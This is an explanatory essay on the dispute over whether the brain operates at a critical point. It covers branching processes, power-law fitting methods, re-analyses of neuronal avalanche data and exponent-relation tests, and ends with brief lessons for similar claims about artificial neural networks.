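# Lessons from the brain criticality controversy for physics-inspired claims about neural networks

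## Phase transitions, criticality and why power laws are taken as a sign of them

A phase transition is a qualitative change in the collective behaviour of a large system as one setting crosses a threshold. For example, water freezes when cooled enough, and iron loses its magnetism when heated enough. Criticality means being at, or very near, the threshold of one kind of phase transition, called a continuous transition. Physicists developed the theory for ordinary matter, and other researchers have since applied it to earthquakes, flocks of birds and brains.

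In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex followed a power law, meaning that the frequency of bursts of size s was proportional to s raised to a fixed negative power. Many researchers concluded that the brain sits at a critical point. Beggs (2022) still defends that view in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, but Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, showed that two non-critical systems pass the tests that one prominent study relied on. People now make similar arguments about artificial neural networks. The physics behind these arguments is easiest to explain with a magnet.

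### A magnet

*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) introduces phase transitions with the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. Each site on a grid has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, and heat flips spins at random. Temperature is the control parameter, the setting that moves the system between phases. The order parameter is the measured quantity that distinguishes the phases. In this model it is the magnetisation, the average of all the spins.

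In a hot magnet, the up and down spins cancel and the magnetisation is zero. As the magnet cools, the magnetisation stays at zero down to a critical temperature, then grows smoothly as more spins align in one direction. Physicists call this transition continuous because the order parameter, here the magnetisation, does not jump. When ice melts, its density changes abruptly, which makes melting a first-order transition. Critical points belong to continuous transitions, so a sudden jump in some measured quantity is, if anything, evidence against criticality.

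The critical point is special because of the correlation length, the distance over which one spin's direction helps predict another's. This length is a few sites in a hot magnet, but it grows without limit as the temperature approaches the critical value. At that value, the grid holds patches of aligned spins of every size, with smaller patches inside larger ones. *Colloquium* (Muñoz, 2018), a review of criticality in living systems, adds that systems near a critical point generally respond very strongly to a small push and take longer and longer to settle after a disturbance.

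Power laws follow from the missing length scale. If nothing in the system sets a typical size, measuring sizes in different units can change the distribution only by a constant factor. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) shows that power laws are the only distributions with this property. With an exponent of 3/2, for instance, events four times as large are one-eighth as frequent, whether the sizes compared are 1 and 4 or 1,000 and 4,000.

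Physical systems that differ in almost every detail can share the same exponents. Physicists call this universality, and it is a large part of criticality's appeal for neuroscience. If it holds, a crude model can give the right exponents for a brain without modeling individual neurons realistically.

Kadanoff points out that no finite system has a true phase transition. The thermodynamic behaviour of the Ising model follows from a sum of exponentials, one for each arrangement of the spins, and a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth. Only an infinite grid can have a perfectly sharp threshold. In a real magnet, the change gets steeper as the magnet gets larger. Grid size also limits power laws, because no patch can be larger than the grid. At the critical point, the largest patches grow with the grid in a regular way, so curves from grids of different sizes fall on top of one another after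 rescaling. This finite-size scaling can be used as a test for criticality, because away from the critical point the largest patches soon stop growing, however large the grid becomes.

### A sandpile

Someone has to set the magnet's temperature to bring it to its critical point. Earthquake energies also follow a power law, although nobody sets the stress in the Earth's crust. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move to their critical point without outside tuning. They called this self-organised criticality and illustrated it with a model sandpile.

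*Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) gives a simplified version of the sandpile model. Each site can hold one grain. When a second grain lands on a site, the site topples and passes two grains to other sites chosen at random, which may topple in turn. Grains leave the pile only at its edge. Once the toppling stops, a new grain drops on a random site.

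Let p be the fraction of sites that already hold a grain. Each toppling sends out two grains, and each of those has a chance p of landing on an occupied site, so one toppling causes 2p more on average. If p is below 1/2, avalanches die out before they reach the edge, hardly any grains leave, and p rises. If p is above 1/2, avalanches reach the edge and carry many grains off, so p falls. p therefore returns to 1/2, where each toppling causes one more on average. Zapperi and colleagues (1995), in *Self-Organized Branching Processes*, turned this feedback into an explicit rule that raises p slightly after an avalanche that stops short of the edge and lowers it slightly after one that carries many grains over it.

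The argument requires that grains arrive slowly enough for each avalanche to finish before the next grain lands, and that no grains vanish in the interior of the pile. If either condition fails, Muñoz explains, the system wanders back and forth around the critical point instead of settling on it. This case applies to the brain, because neurons leak charge and input never stops.

### The branching process

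The avalanches in this sandpile are an example of a branching process. Each active unit independently activates a random number of others, and the avalanche ends when none of the newly active units activates another. The branching ratio, σ, is the average number of units that one active unit activates. Suppose that this number follows a Poisson distribution, so that a unit activates k others with probability σ^k e^(−σ)/k!. This is the natural choice when each unit has many possible targets and a small chance of activating any one of them.

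Let q be the probability that the activity dies out, which depends on σ. An avalanche dies out exactly when the avalanches started by its first-generation offspring all die out, so q must equal the average of q^k, where k is the number of those offspring. For Poisson offspring, this average is e^(−σ(1−q)). q = 1 is always a solution, but when σ is greater than 1 there is also a solution below 1, which is then the correct one. The probability of lasting forever, 1 − q, is therefore zero for every σ up to 1 and then rises from zero, reaching about 0.18 at σ = 1.1. In Corral and Font-Clos's parallel with the magnet, σ is the control parameter, 1 − q is the order parameter, and the transition at σ = 1 is continuous. The process is subcritical below σ = 1 and supercritical above it.

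The distribution of avalanche sizes takes a few more steps. An avalanche of s units contains s − 1 offspring, because every unit except the first has a parent. The offspring counts of s units add up to a Poisson number with mean σs, and the chance that this number equals s − 1 is (σs)^(s−1) e^(−σs)/(s−1)!. That figure is too high, since it includes orderings in which the activity would have run out early. By a result called the Otter–Dwass theorem the correct share is one in s, and dividing by s gives

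P(s) = (σs)^(s−1) e^(−σs) / s!

This is the Borel distribution. *Avalanches in an excitable network* (2019) proves that avalanche sizes in a model network of excitable units approach a distribution from the same family as the network grows, provided σ is at most 1.

For large s, Stirling's approximation replaces s! with √(2πs)(s/e)^s, and the formula becomes

P(s) ≈ s^(−3/2) e^(−s/c) / (σ√(2π)), where c = 1/(σ − 1 − ln σ).

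At σ = 1, σ − 1 − ln σ is zero, so the cut-off c is infinite and the avalanche sizes follow a pure power law with exponent τ = 3/2. Below 1, the power law holds only for sizes well under c, and the exponential factor makes much larger avalanches very rare. Corral and Font-Clos note that any offspring distribution with a finite variance, not just the Poisson, gives τ = 3/2 at σ = 1, which is another example of universality. Avalanche durations also follow a power law at σ = 1, with exponent α = 2.

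The trouble for anyone with data is how large c gets before σ reaches 1.

| σ | Mean size, 1/(1 − σ) | Cut-off c | Frequency of size 100, relative to σ = 1 | Frequency of size 1,000, relative to σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 190 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 | 50 | about 4,900 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 20,000 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 | 1 |

In a recording of a few thousand avalanches, the largest with about 100 events, the shape of the size distribution cannot show whether σ is 0.98 or 1. Between sizes 1 and 100, the expected frequencies for the two values never differ by more than about 2 percent. The recording will include only one or two avalanches of exactly 100 events, so chance alone produces much larger differences than that. *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (Baró, 2019) describes the same problem in a branching model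 of earthquake aftershocks, where the Borel curve for a branching ratio of about 0.99 was indistinguishable from a power law over the observed range.

A defender of criticality can reply that σ = 0.98 is close enough to 1 to count, and perhaps it is. But smaller recordings make it harder to rule out even lower values of σ. If the largest recorded avalanche has 20 events, the curve for σ = 0.9 also stays within about 11 percent of the critical one, and the average avalanche at σ = 0.9 has only ten events.

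A cut-off does not show that a system is subcritical either, because a critical system of limited size also has one. Enlarging the system distinguishes the two, because the cut-off stays near 190 at σ = 0.9 but keeps rising at σ = 1.

### A power law with no transition

So a large system at a critical point should produce power laws. The reverse inference is much weaker, and a two-line example is enough to break it. Let a quantity grow exponentially, X = e^(at), and let it stop at a random moment T, with a constant chance b per unit of time, so that P(T > t) = e^(−bt). Then

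P(X > x) = P(T > (ln x)/a) = e^(−b(ln x)/a) = x^(−b/a).

This is a power law, but the system that produces it has no phases and no interacting parts. It has no threshold to tune to, because any positive a and b give a power law and changing them only shifts the exponent. If b is half of a, the frequency of size x falls as x^(−3/2), as in the critical branching process.

Newman attributes the mechanism to Reed and Hughes, who suggested that versions of it might explain the sizes of cities and incomes. His survey covers several such mechanisms, and he also remarks that most power laws found in experiments probably do not come from phase transitions. A power law is still some evidence for criticality, but how much depends on how plausible the other mechanisms are for the system being studied, which can't be determined from the histogram.

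### Four claims

Arguments about criticality tend to run together four claims:

1. The data follow a power law.
2. The system is near a critical point.
3. The system tunes itself to that point.
4. Being there improves how the system works.

A power law describes a set of measurements, and careful statistics can in principle settle whether it fits. Saying that a system is near a critical point is a claim about how it would behave under other conditions, such as with a slightly higher or lower control parameter or with more units. Making that claim properly requires saying what the two phases are. This is still an open question for the brain, and *Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations* opens with the question of what the phase transition is, if the brain is critical. Muñoz reviews several candidates, including the transition between activity that dies out and activity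 that persists, and the one between neurons that fire independently and neurons that fire in step.

A system can be critical without tuning itself, as when a thermostat holds a magnet at its critical temperature. Evidence for self-tuning would be a feedback that returns the system to the critical point after something pushes it away. Such a feedback also hides the transition, because it keeps the system from staying on either side. Corral and Font-Clos point out that if the Earth's crust keeps returning to its threshold for earthquakes, seismologists get almost no chance to observe it above or below that threshold, and that as of 2012 nobody had found the underlying transition.

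A system can be critical without benefiting from it. The sandpile tunes itself to criticality but performs no useful function. To show a benefit, an experimenter has to measure performance while varying the control parameter and find that it peaks at the threshold. Hearing is probably the best-supported case. Muñoz describes evidence that hair cells in the inner ear regulate themselves to the brink of spontaneous oscillation, where the response to a tone of strength F, at the cell's own frequency, grows as F^(1/3), so the cell amplifies fainter tones more. But the brink for a single cell is not a phase transition, which requires many coupled units, and *The Analysis of Mammalian Hearing Systems* concludes in its full title that the evidence supports a benefit for representing information "but not computation". Tian, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality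 in the brain*, warn that researchers often misunderstand the functional benefits or generalise them too far.

Beggs says the criticality hypothesis could matter because criticality is associated with optimal information processing and health. That is a fair reason for interest, but a reader can accept the power law without accepting that the brain is near a critical point, or accept both and still doubt the benefit.

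### Why this matters for trained networks

The same inference from statistics to mechanism now appears in work on artificial neural networks. Researchers find a power law in a network's activity or weights, or a sharp change during training, and argue that the network is near a critical point. *The Analysis of Mammalian Hearing Systems* lists, among other prominent conjectures, that artificial neural networks operate at critical points because of the computational benefits. This conjecture combines two claims, that networks operate at critical points and that they benefit from doing so.

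If a network produces a power law because it is close to a critical point, small changes to it can have large effects, it will recover slowly from disturbances, and crossing the threshold will change its behaviour qualitatively. People responsible for its safety could then watch for slow recovery as a warning. If the power law instead comes from something like growth that stops at random, there is no threshold for this monitoring to detect.

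Researchers who study trained networks have a big advantage over neuroscientists. They can record every unit, change one setting at a time and train the same design at ten sizes, so collecting the evidence that is hardest to get from a brain takes them mainly computing time.

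## Avalanches in rat cortex and the dispute over power-law fits

Beggs and Plenz placed slices of rat cortex on a grid of 60 electrodes spaced 0.2 mm apart. They kept seven slices alive in culture for about four weeks and then recorded from each for at least ten hours. Another nine slices came fresh from adult rats and needed drugs to become active.

Beggs and Plenz analysed the local field potential, a slow voltage to which many nearby cells contribute. A sharp negative peak in this voltage usually means that a group of neurons near the electrode fired together. They counted a negative peak as an event if it exceeded about three standard deviations of the noise. They divided the recording into short time bins and looked for neuronal avalanches, which are runs of consecutive bins that each contain at least one event, with an empty bin before and after the run. The size of an avalanche is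 its number of events, and its duration is its number of bins.

In the cultures, the avalanche sizes fell on a straight line on log-log axes, up to a cut-off near 60, the number of electrodes. The slope depended on the bin width, because wide bins bridge short silences and merge small avalanches, while narrow bins break up large ones. The size exponent τ fell from about 2 with 1 ms bins to about 1.2 with 16 ms bins. Beggs and Plenz set the bin width to the average interval between successive events anywhere on the grid, about 4 ms. At that width τ was 1.50 and the duration exponent α was close to 2, as in a critical branching process. The fresh slices gave a similar τ of 1.58, but only over sizes from 1 to 8.

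Beggs and Plenz also estimated the branching ratio σ directly, by dividing the number of active electrodes in an avalanche's second bin by the number in its first. The average was 1.04 for avalanches that began at a single electrode and 0.90 for the rest. Shifting the events randomly by up to 4 ms lowered σ to 0.7. They concluded that activity in the cultures spreads as a critical branching process, and that the cultures reached this state without outside tuning. They also simulated small layered networks, which transmitted the most information when σ was close to 1, and suggested that cortex benefits in the same way. They therefore made all four of the claims distinguished earlier, basing the last on a simulation.

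At a bin width of about 4 ms, the exponent τ and σ both reached their critical values. The choice of width would look suspicious if only τ had matched, since some width between 1 and 16 ms was bound to give an exponent of 1.5, but σ also changes with bin width. When Beggs and Plenz ignored some electrodes so that the rest were 0.4 or 0.6 mm apart, their rule called for wider bins, and τ stayed between 1.49 and 1.55, which makes a coincidence less likely. The estimate is still imprecise, because both averages for σ had a standard deviation of 0.19, and nobody can distinguish σ = 0.9 from σ = 1 by eye in a size distribution that ends near 60.

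### Array size and shuffling

Two further checks seemed to support criticality. When Beggs and Plenz analysed only half or a quarter of the grid, the cut-off fell to the number of remaining electrodes. Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, found the same in living rats and monkeys. When they divided avalanche sizes by the number of electrodes, the curves for different numbers of electrodes coincided.

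This resembles finite-size scaling, but dropping electrodes shrinks the recorded area while the tissue stays the same size. An electrode in the cultures rarely fired twice in one avalanche, so an avalanche's measured size could hardly exceed the number of electrodes. Any activity that often spreads across the whole grid would therefore have a cut-off at that size. The check does show that many bursts are at least as large as the grid.

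In the other check, Klaus and colleagues shuffled each electrode's bins, keeping its number of events, and got a distribution of the exponential type. Independent bins produce this type of distribution because, if each has a fixed chance p of containing an event, a run lasts exactly d bins with probability p^(d−1)(1 − p), which falls exponentially with d. The power law therefore depends on electrodes being active together. Shuffling would also destroy the effect of an outside input that drives many electrodes at once, so it cannot show that activity spreads from one electrode to another.

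### Why a straight line is weak evidence

If P(s) is proportional to s^(−τ), then log P(s) equals a constant minus τ log s, so plotting log P(s) against log s gives a straight line with slope −τ. Many other distributions also give nearly straight lines over the range a recording covers.

An exponential distribution, proportional to e^(−λs), has slope −λs on log-log axes. The curve gets steeper as s grows, but the change is easy to miss over a narrow range. A straight line fitted to a perfect exponential between sizes 1 and 10 explains 92 percent of the variance (R² = 0.92) for any λ, if the points are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis. Between 1 and 60, the range of the rat recordings, R² drops to 0.80. Beggs and Plenz reported an average R² of 0.98, which is evidence against a pure exponential.

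A straight line on a log-log plot is much weaker evidence against a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. If that bell curve has mean 0 and variance 4, a straight line fitted between sizes 1 and 60 has a slope of −1.51 and an R² of 0.99. A reader of the plot would report a power law with the exponent of a critical branching process.

Fitting the line by least squares adds its own errors. Each point gets the same weight, although the point for size 1 may represent thousands of avalanches and the point for size 50 only a handful. Sizes that never occurred drop out because zero has no logarithm. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* used random numbers drawn from a power law with a known exponent to show that straight-line fits tend to get the exponent wrong. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical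 data*, add that even an accurate least-squares fit does not indicate whether the data follow a power law. They proposed a three-part method, which both sides of the brain dispute then used.

**Maximum likelihood** finds the exponent under which the observed sizes would have been most probable. For a continuous power law above a lower limit s_min, the logarithm of that probability is

n ln((τ − 1)/s_min) − τ Σ ln(s_i/s_min),

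where s_1 to s_n are the observed sizes. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives

τ = 1 + n / Σ ln(s_i/s_min).

Maximum likelihood estimation weights every avalanche equally and doesn't require a histogram. For whole-number sizes, a computer has to search for the exponent that maximizes the likelihood, but the principle is the same. The method returns a best-fitting exponent even for data that follow no power law.

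The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks the fit by comparing, for every size s, the share of avalanches no larger than s in the data with the share the fitted power law predicts, and taking the largest gap. The analyst picks the s_min that makes this gap smallest, then generates perhaps 1,000 artificial samples from the fitted power law and measures the same gap for each. The p-value is the share of artificial samples that fit worse than the real data. A p-value below 0.1 counts against the power law, but a high one shows only that the data haven't ruled it out.

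Klaus and colleagues object that this p-value depends heavily on sample size. Almost any curve passes the test when there are few avalanches, but a trivial deviation is enough to fail it when there are very many. For example, in a critical branching process with Poisson offspring, 36.8 percent of avalanches have size 1, while an exact power law with exponent 3/2 predicts 38.3 percent. In a sample of 50,000 avalanches, that difference of 1.5 percentage points is well above the 0.4 or so that chance alone typically produces, so a strict test could reject the power law even though the system is exactly critical.

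**A likelihood ratio** compares the power law with a rival, such as an exponential. The analyst fits both to the same avalanches and subtracts one log-likelihood from the other. The sign of the difference shows which distribution fits better, though even that one may fit badly. The variation of the difference from avalanche to avalanche shows whether chance could explain the sign.

### Awake cats and thresholded noise

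Touboul and Destexhe (2010), in *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?*, applied these methods to field potentials from eight pairs of electrodes in the cortex of awake cats. They varied the detection threshold and measured avalanche size both by summing the peaks' voltages and by counting the peaks. They also repeated the analysis with positive peaks, which showed no relation to the firing of nearby neurons.

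| Size measured by | Peaks | Threshold | Fitted τ | p-value | Share of data covered | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed voltage | negative | low | 5.32 | 0.94 | 4% | exponential |
| Summed voltage | negative | high | 2.01 | 0 | 88% | exponential |
| Summed voltage | positive | low | 2.97 | 0.70 | 9% | exponential |
| Summed voltage | positive | high | 1.93 | 0 | 93% | exponential |
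| Number of peaks | negative | low | 1.26 | 0.83 | 18% | undecided |
| Number of peaks | negative | high | 1.74 | 0.97 | 100% | undecided |
| Number of peaks | positive | low | 1.20 | 0.60 | 54% | undecided |
| Number of peaks | positive | high | 1.54 | 0.91 | 100% | undecided |

The power law fits poorly when avalanche size is measured by voltage. It either fails the test or passes only on a small part of the data, and its exponent more than doubles when the threshold for negative peaks is lowered. It fits better when size is measured by counting peaks. With a high threshold, it fits all the data, and the likelihood ratio can't distinguish it from an exponential. But positive peaks, which have no visible relation to firing, fit just as well, and their exponent of 1.54 is almost exactly the critical value. That value is therefore poor evidence for cascades of firing. A defender could answer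 that positive and negative peaks are part of the same fluctuating voltage, so the timing of the positive peaks may partly depend on that of the negative ones.

Touboul and Destexhe also moved the negative peaks to random times, and the avalanches still looked like a power law on log-log axes when the threshold was high. This conflicts with Klaus and colleagues' shuffling result. The number of electrodes may explain the conflict, because eight electrodes produce a narrower range of avalanche sizes, over which exponentials and power laws look alike.

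Touboul and Destexhe then turned from brain recordings to models. They modelled a voltage as the sum of brief pulses arriving at random, and also used a mathematically simpler version that approximated the pulses as continuous noise. Neither model has a critical point, yet the sizes of peaks above a high threshold again fell close to a straight line on log-log axes, and three of four power-law fits passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

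The power-law fits were fits to a short stretch of an almost exponential curve. The peaks ran from 10 to 25 in the model's units, with a decay rate λ of about 0.7 for the pulses and 2.4 for the continuous noise. On log-log axes, an exponential has a steepness of λs at peak size s, so the fitted exponents should lie between 7 and 18 for the pulses and between 24 and 60 for the continuous noise. They were 10 and 15 for the pulses and 44 and 48 for the continuous noise. This undermines arguments that rely on straight lines on such plots, but random noise of this kind does not explain why the exponent in the rat cultures was 1.5.

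Touboul and Destexhe also included a positive control, a simulated network of neurons that tunes itself to criticality. Its avalanches gave τ = 1.44 with a p-value of 0.85, and the power law fit decisively better than the exponential. The result held with 2,000 avalanches, about as many as were recorded from the cats, so a small sample does not explain why the power law failed in the cat data. But the control does not rule out an effect of recording through eight electrodes in a much larger brain, because the simulated avalanche sizes were not measured that way.

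### Two re-analyses that disagree

Klaus and colleagues tested 16 sets of field-potential recordings from seven rat cultures, seven anaesthetised rats and two awake monkeys. A typical set had tens of thousands of avalanches. Least squares, maximum likelihood and minimising the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance all gave exponents close to 1.5. The power law fitted better than the exponential in all 16 sets. In one monkey, they raised the detection threshold from 1.5 to 5 standard deviations, and the power law fitted better at every threshold, unlike in the cat recordings.

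They then compared a lognormal to a power law with an exponential cut-off, so that both curves had two adjustable parameters. The power law with a cut-off fitted better in all 16 sets, and the difference was significant in 12. This is good evidence about the shape of the distribution but weaker evidence for criticality, because a subcritical branching process also produces that shape.

Dehghani, Hatsopoulos and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings* (2012). They studied three cats, three monkeys and two people with epilepsy, awake or in natural sleep, mostly with arrays of about 100 electrodes. They analysed both field potentials and the firing of individual neurons (spikes), with up to 160 neurons per recording.

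Spike avalanches never clearly followed a power law. When a power law did fit the larger avalanches, the average exponent for a recording was between 2.8 and 4.6, which Dehghani and colleagues considered too high for a self-organised critical system. In 10 of the 17 spike data sets, the average p-value was above 0.1, too high to reject a power law, so their case depends more on the exponents and on how little of the data the fits covered.

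The size distributions of field-potential avalanches looked straight on log-log axes, but they curved when Dehghani and colleagues plotted the share of avalanches larger than each size, a cumulative measure that is less noisy at large sizes. Positive peaks again behaved much like negative ones.

Much of the disagreement is about the range of avalanche sizes each side fitted. Klaus and colleagues used sizes from 1 up to the number of electrodes. Dehghani and colleagues object that small avalanches may not follow the power law, so they estimated the lower limit from the data, which improved the fits but raised the exponents far above 1.5. They also object to the upper limit, because an avalanche can exceed the number of electrodes by returning to some of them. In one monkey's motor cortex, that limit would have excluded most of the spike avalanches.

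The objection to the upper limit is strong when avalanches often return to the same electrodes. The lower limit of 1 is easier to defend, because a critical branching process follows its power law closely from the smallest sizes. If the power law holds only for the few largest avalanches, the branching process describes the rest poorly.

Dehghani and colleagues got their best fits from the sum of two exponentials, and suggested that one might reflect excitatory neurons and the other inhibitory ones. But the good fit is weak evidence for two separate processes. The curve has four free parameters, and since a power law is a mixture of exponentials with many different decay rates, two exponentials can approximate a power law over a limited range.

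Priesemann, Wibral and colleagues (2014) found in *Spike avalanches in vivo suggest a driven, slightly subcritical brain state* that a lognormal distribution best described the avalanches in 16 of 17 spike recordings from rats, monkeys and a cat, though the likelihood of a power law with a cut-off was only about 1 percent worse.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dehghani and colleagues accept the evidence from cultures, and Dehghani (2012), in *Revisiting the Critical Brain*, writes that cultures and slices may be close to criticality. Klaus and colleagues did not analyse spikes. So the statistics support a power law with an exponent near 1.5 for field potentials in cultures, up to the size of the array, and they count against a clean power law for spikes in awake animals. The direct conflict is over field potentials in awake animals, where the result depends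 on the threshold and the range. No fitting method can explain why spikes and field potentials differ, because that depends on what electrodes measure.

### What a better fit cannot show

Even complete agreement on the shape of the distribution would not establish what mechanism produces avalanches. Before the statistical dispute began, Plenz and Chialvo (2009) conceded in *Scaling properties of neuronal avalanches are consistent with critical dynamics* that the origin of avalanches cannot be determined from their sizes and durations.

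They therefore tilted the dish slowly back and forth, which made the activity rise and fall about fivefold but barely changed τ, from 1.52 to 1.54. They took this as a sign that whatever triggers avalanches works on a slower time scale than the avalanches do, as in the sandpile. They also found that avalanches clustered in time. At a time t from any given avalanche, the rate of others fell in proportion to 1/t for up to about a second, much as aftershocks become rarer after an earthquake.

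The comparison with earthquakes is weaker evidence for criticality than it seems. Shuffling the order of the silent periods hardly affected the 1/t pattern, so most of it must follow from how long the silences are, and any process with the same mix of short and long silences would show it, critical or not. The sizes of later avalanches also declined with time. That pattern disappeared when Plenz and Chialvo shuffled the sizes, which is better evidence that successive avalanches are related. But such a relation does not establish criticality, and Plenz and Chialvo themselves considered an unambiguous proof of it unrealistic.

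A failed power-law fit is just as hard to interpret. Priesemann and colleagues simulated a critical network of 2,500 neurons and analysed only 100 of them, roughly as many as an experimenter can record. Sampling so few neurons broke up avalanches and made the size distribution depend on bin width, which it did not when they analysed every neuron. An awake brain could therefore be critical even if its spikes do not follow a power law.

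## The exponent test and the non-critical systems that pass it

Avalanche sizes alone could not settle the dispute, so researchers borrowed tests from physics that power laws from non-critical systems would be less likely to pass. Sethna, Dahmen and Myers (2001) studied systems that respond in bursts, such as magnets whose magnetisation changes in small jumps. In *Crackling Noise*, they recommended comparing the average shapes of avalanches, which can distinguish types of critical system more sharply than exponents can. Beggs presents the tests that came out of this work as the field's answer to the objection that many mechanisms produce power laws.

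### The exponent relation

The theory predicts three power laws at a critical point. The frequency of avalanches of size s falls as s^(−τ), the frequency of avalanches of duration T falls as T^(−α), and the average size of avalanches of duration T grows as T^γ.

These exponents constrain one another. Suppose that every avalanche of duration T has a size close to cT^γ, for some constant c. Then the avalanches that last longer than T are the same ones that are larger than cT^γ. The share lasting longer than T falls as T^(−(α−1)), because adding up the tail of a power law lowers its exponent by one. For the same reason, the share larger than s falls as s^(−(τ−1)), which at s = cT^γ is proportional to T^(−γ(τ−1)). The two shares are equal, so

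γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

The exponent relation, γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1), holds even if sizes scatter around their average for a given duration T, provided the scatter also grows as T^γ. In the critical branching process, τ = 3/2 and α = 2 give γ = 2, the correct value.

The relation does exclude some non-critical systems. For example, exponential growth that stops at a random moment produces a power law in size but an exponential distribution of durations, so it fails the test. But the derivation of the relation does not involve a critical point. In *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) object that the relation holds in any scale-invariant system, whatever the reason for its scale invariance. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the three power laws are real and consistent with each other, but only weak evidence of what causes them.

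The relation is also hard to test precisely. When α is 2, an error that lowers τ from 1.5 to 1.4 raises the predicted γ from 2 to 2.5.

### Shape collapse

The second test compares how activity rises and falls in avalanches of different durations. For each duration T, the analyst averages the number of active neurons at each moment across avalanches, then divides time by T and the averaged activity by T^(γ−1). The second factor follows from the size law. Average size grows as T^γ, and size is duration times average activity, so average activity must grow as T^(γ−1). If the rescaled curves for different durations coincide, the data show shape collapse. They would not coincide if, for example, short avalanches peaked early and long ones levelled off.

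In the critical branching process, the common curve is a parabola. *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches* (2019) points out that the collapse also gives a third estimate of γ, in addition to the direct fit of size against duration and the value predicted from τ and α.

### Cultured slices and anaesthetised rats

In *Universal Critical Dynamics in High Resolution Neuronal Avalanche Data*, Friedman, Ito and colleagues (2012) applied both tests to slices of rat cortex after about a month in culture. Their array had 512 electrodes 0.06 mm apart, which let them record the spikes of 100 to 340 individual neurons. They classed two of ten slices as critical, with τ = 1.6 ± 0.2, α = 1.7 ± 0.2 and γ = 1.30 ± 0.05. For the slice they plotted in detail, they give τ = 1.7 and α = 1.9, which predict a γ of 1.29. The average avalanche shapes in both slices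 collapsed onto near-parabolas. The shapes in the other eight slices, which they classed as subcritical or supercritical, did not collapse, and neither did those in shuffled data.

Most slices failed the test, which counts in the study's favour because a test that everything passes is useless. But the exponent relation was easy to satisfy here, because with errors of 0.2 on both τ and α, the predicted γ could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.7.

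The shape collapse is better evidence, although the results do not match one theory neatly. Mean-field theory, in which every neuron affects every other equally, predicts the parabola but also γ = 2. Friedman and colleagues got γ = 2 when they simulated such a network, and got 1.3 only when the simulation used connection strengths estimated from the recordings. If the exponent depends on how neurons are wired, universality loses much of its appeal. No one has found one set of exponents for cortex either. Fosque, Williams-García and colleagues (2021) report in *Evidence for Quasicritical Brain Dynamics* that measured exponents differ widely between species, between individuals and even over time.

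Fontenele, de Vasconcelos and colleagues applied the tests to living animals in *Criticality between cortical states* (2018). They recorded spikes in the visual cortex of eight rats under urethane, an anaesthetic that lets cortex drift between independent and strongly synchronised firing. They cut the recordings into ten-second windows and sorted these by the coefficient of variation of the overall firing rate (its standard deviation divided by its mean), which is higher when firing is more synchronised.

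Fontenele and colleagues compared the measured γ with the value predicted from τ and α at each level of variability. The two agreed when variability was about 1.4, an intermediate level. This level was about the same in every animal, and the cortex spent most of its time near it. At that level, τ was 1.52 ± 0.09 and α was 1.7 ± 0.1, which together predict a γ of about 1.35. A separate measure of slow fluctuations in the firing rate reached 1 at the same level, which Fontenele and colleagues took as an independent sign of criticality.

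Two curves that change at different rates will often cross somewhere, so one crossing would mean little. It is more impressive that the crossings coincided across animals and with the second measure. Fontenele and colleagues also plotted α against τ and found that exponents from turtle cortex and from Friedman's cultures lay close to the same straight line as their own. They suggest a common mechanism, but any systems that obey the exponent relation with γ near 1.3 will lie near the line α = 1 + 1.3(τ − 1), so the shared line adds little evidence.

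An α of 1.7 does not fit the critical branching process, which has α = 2. Fontenele and colleagues concluded that the transition is instead between steady and oscillating activity, and a simulated network with such a transition gave similar exponents. Recording only a small share of the neurons might also explain the exponents (see the next section).

### A random walk passes both tests

A random walk starts at zero and moves one step up each time a fair coin lands heads and one step down each time it lands tails. If the walk's height represents the number of active neurons, each excursion above zero counts as an avalanche. The avalanche's duration is the number of tosses before the walk returns to zero, and its size is the area under the path.

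The probability that a walk first returns to zero at toss 2n is the binomial coefficient C(2n, n) divided by 4^n(2n − 1). For large n this is close to 1/(2√π n^(3/2)), so α = 3/2. A walk typically moves about √T in T steps, so an excursion of duration T has a height of order √T and an area of order T√T, which makes γ = 3/2. *Time-series thresholding and the definition of avalanche size* (Villegas, di Santo and colleagues, 2019) gives the remaining exponent as τ = 4/3. The relation then predicts γ = (1/2)/(1/3) = 3/2, exactly the value derived above.

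Excursions of different durations T also collapse onto one curve when their heights are divided by √T. When Beggs simulated two billion tosses and included excursions below zero, the exponents satisfied the relation to within 2.9 percent, so a system with no interactions between units passed both tests.

A walk driven by a fair coin is itself a borderline case. If the chance of a step up is 49 percent, excursions much longer than about 5,000 tosses become very rare, and if it is 51 percent, about 4 percent of upward excursions never end. A branching process changes in the same way as σ passes 1, and Beggs describes the biased coins as two phases on either side of the fair one. So the walk is non-critical only in that it has no transition in the collective behaviour of many units. That matters for neuroscience because the criticality hypothesis is about how neurons act together.

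The random walk doesn't have to be exactly unbiased in practice. Villegas and colleagues consider an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a walk with a weak pull back towards its average. It keeps the same exponents up to a cut-off duration, which gets longer as the pull weakens. Many quantities that drift around an average behave roughly like this, perhaps including the strength of an input that many neurons share.

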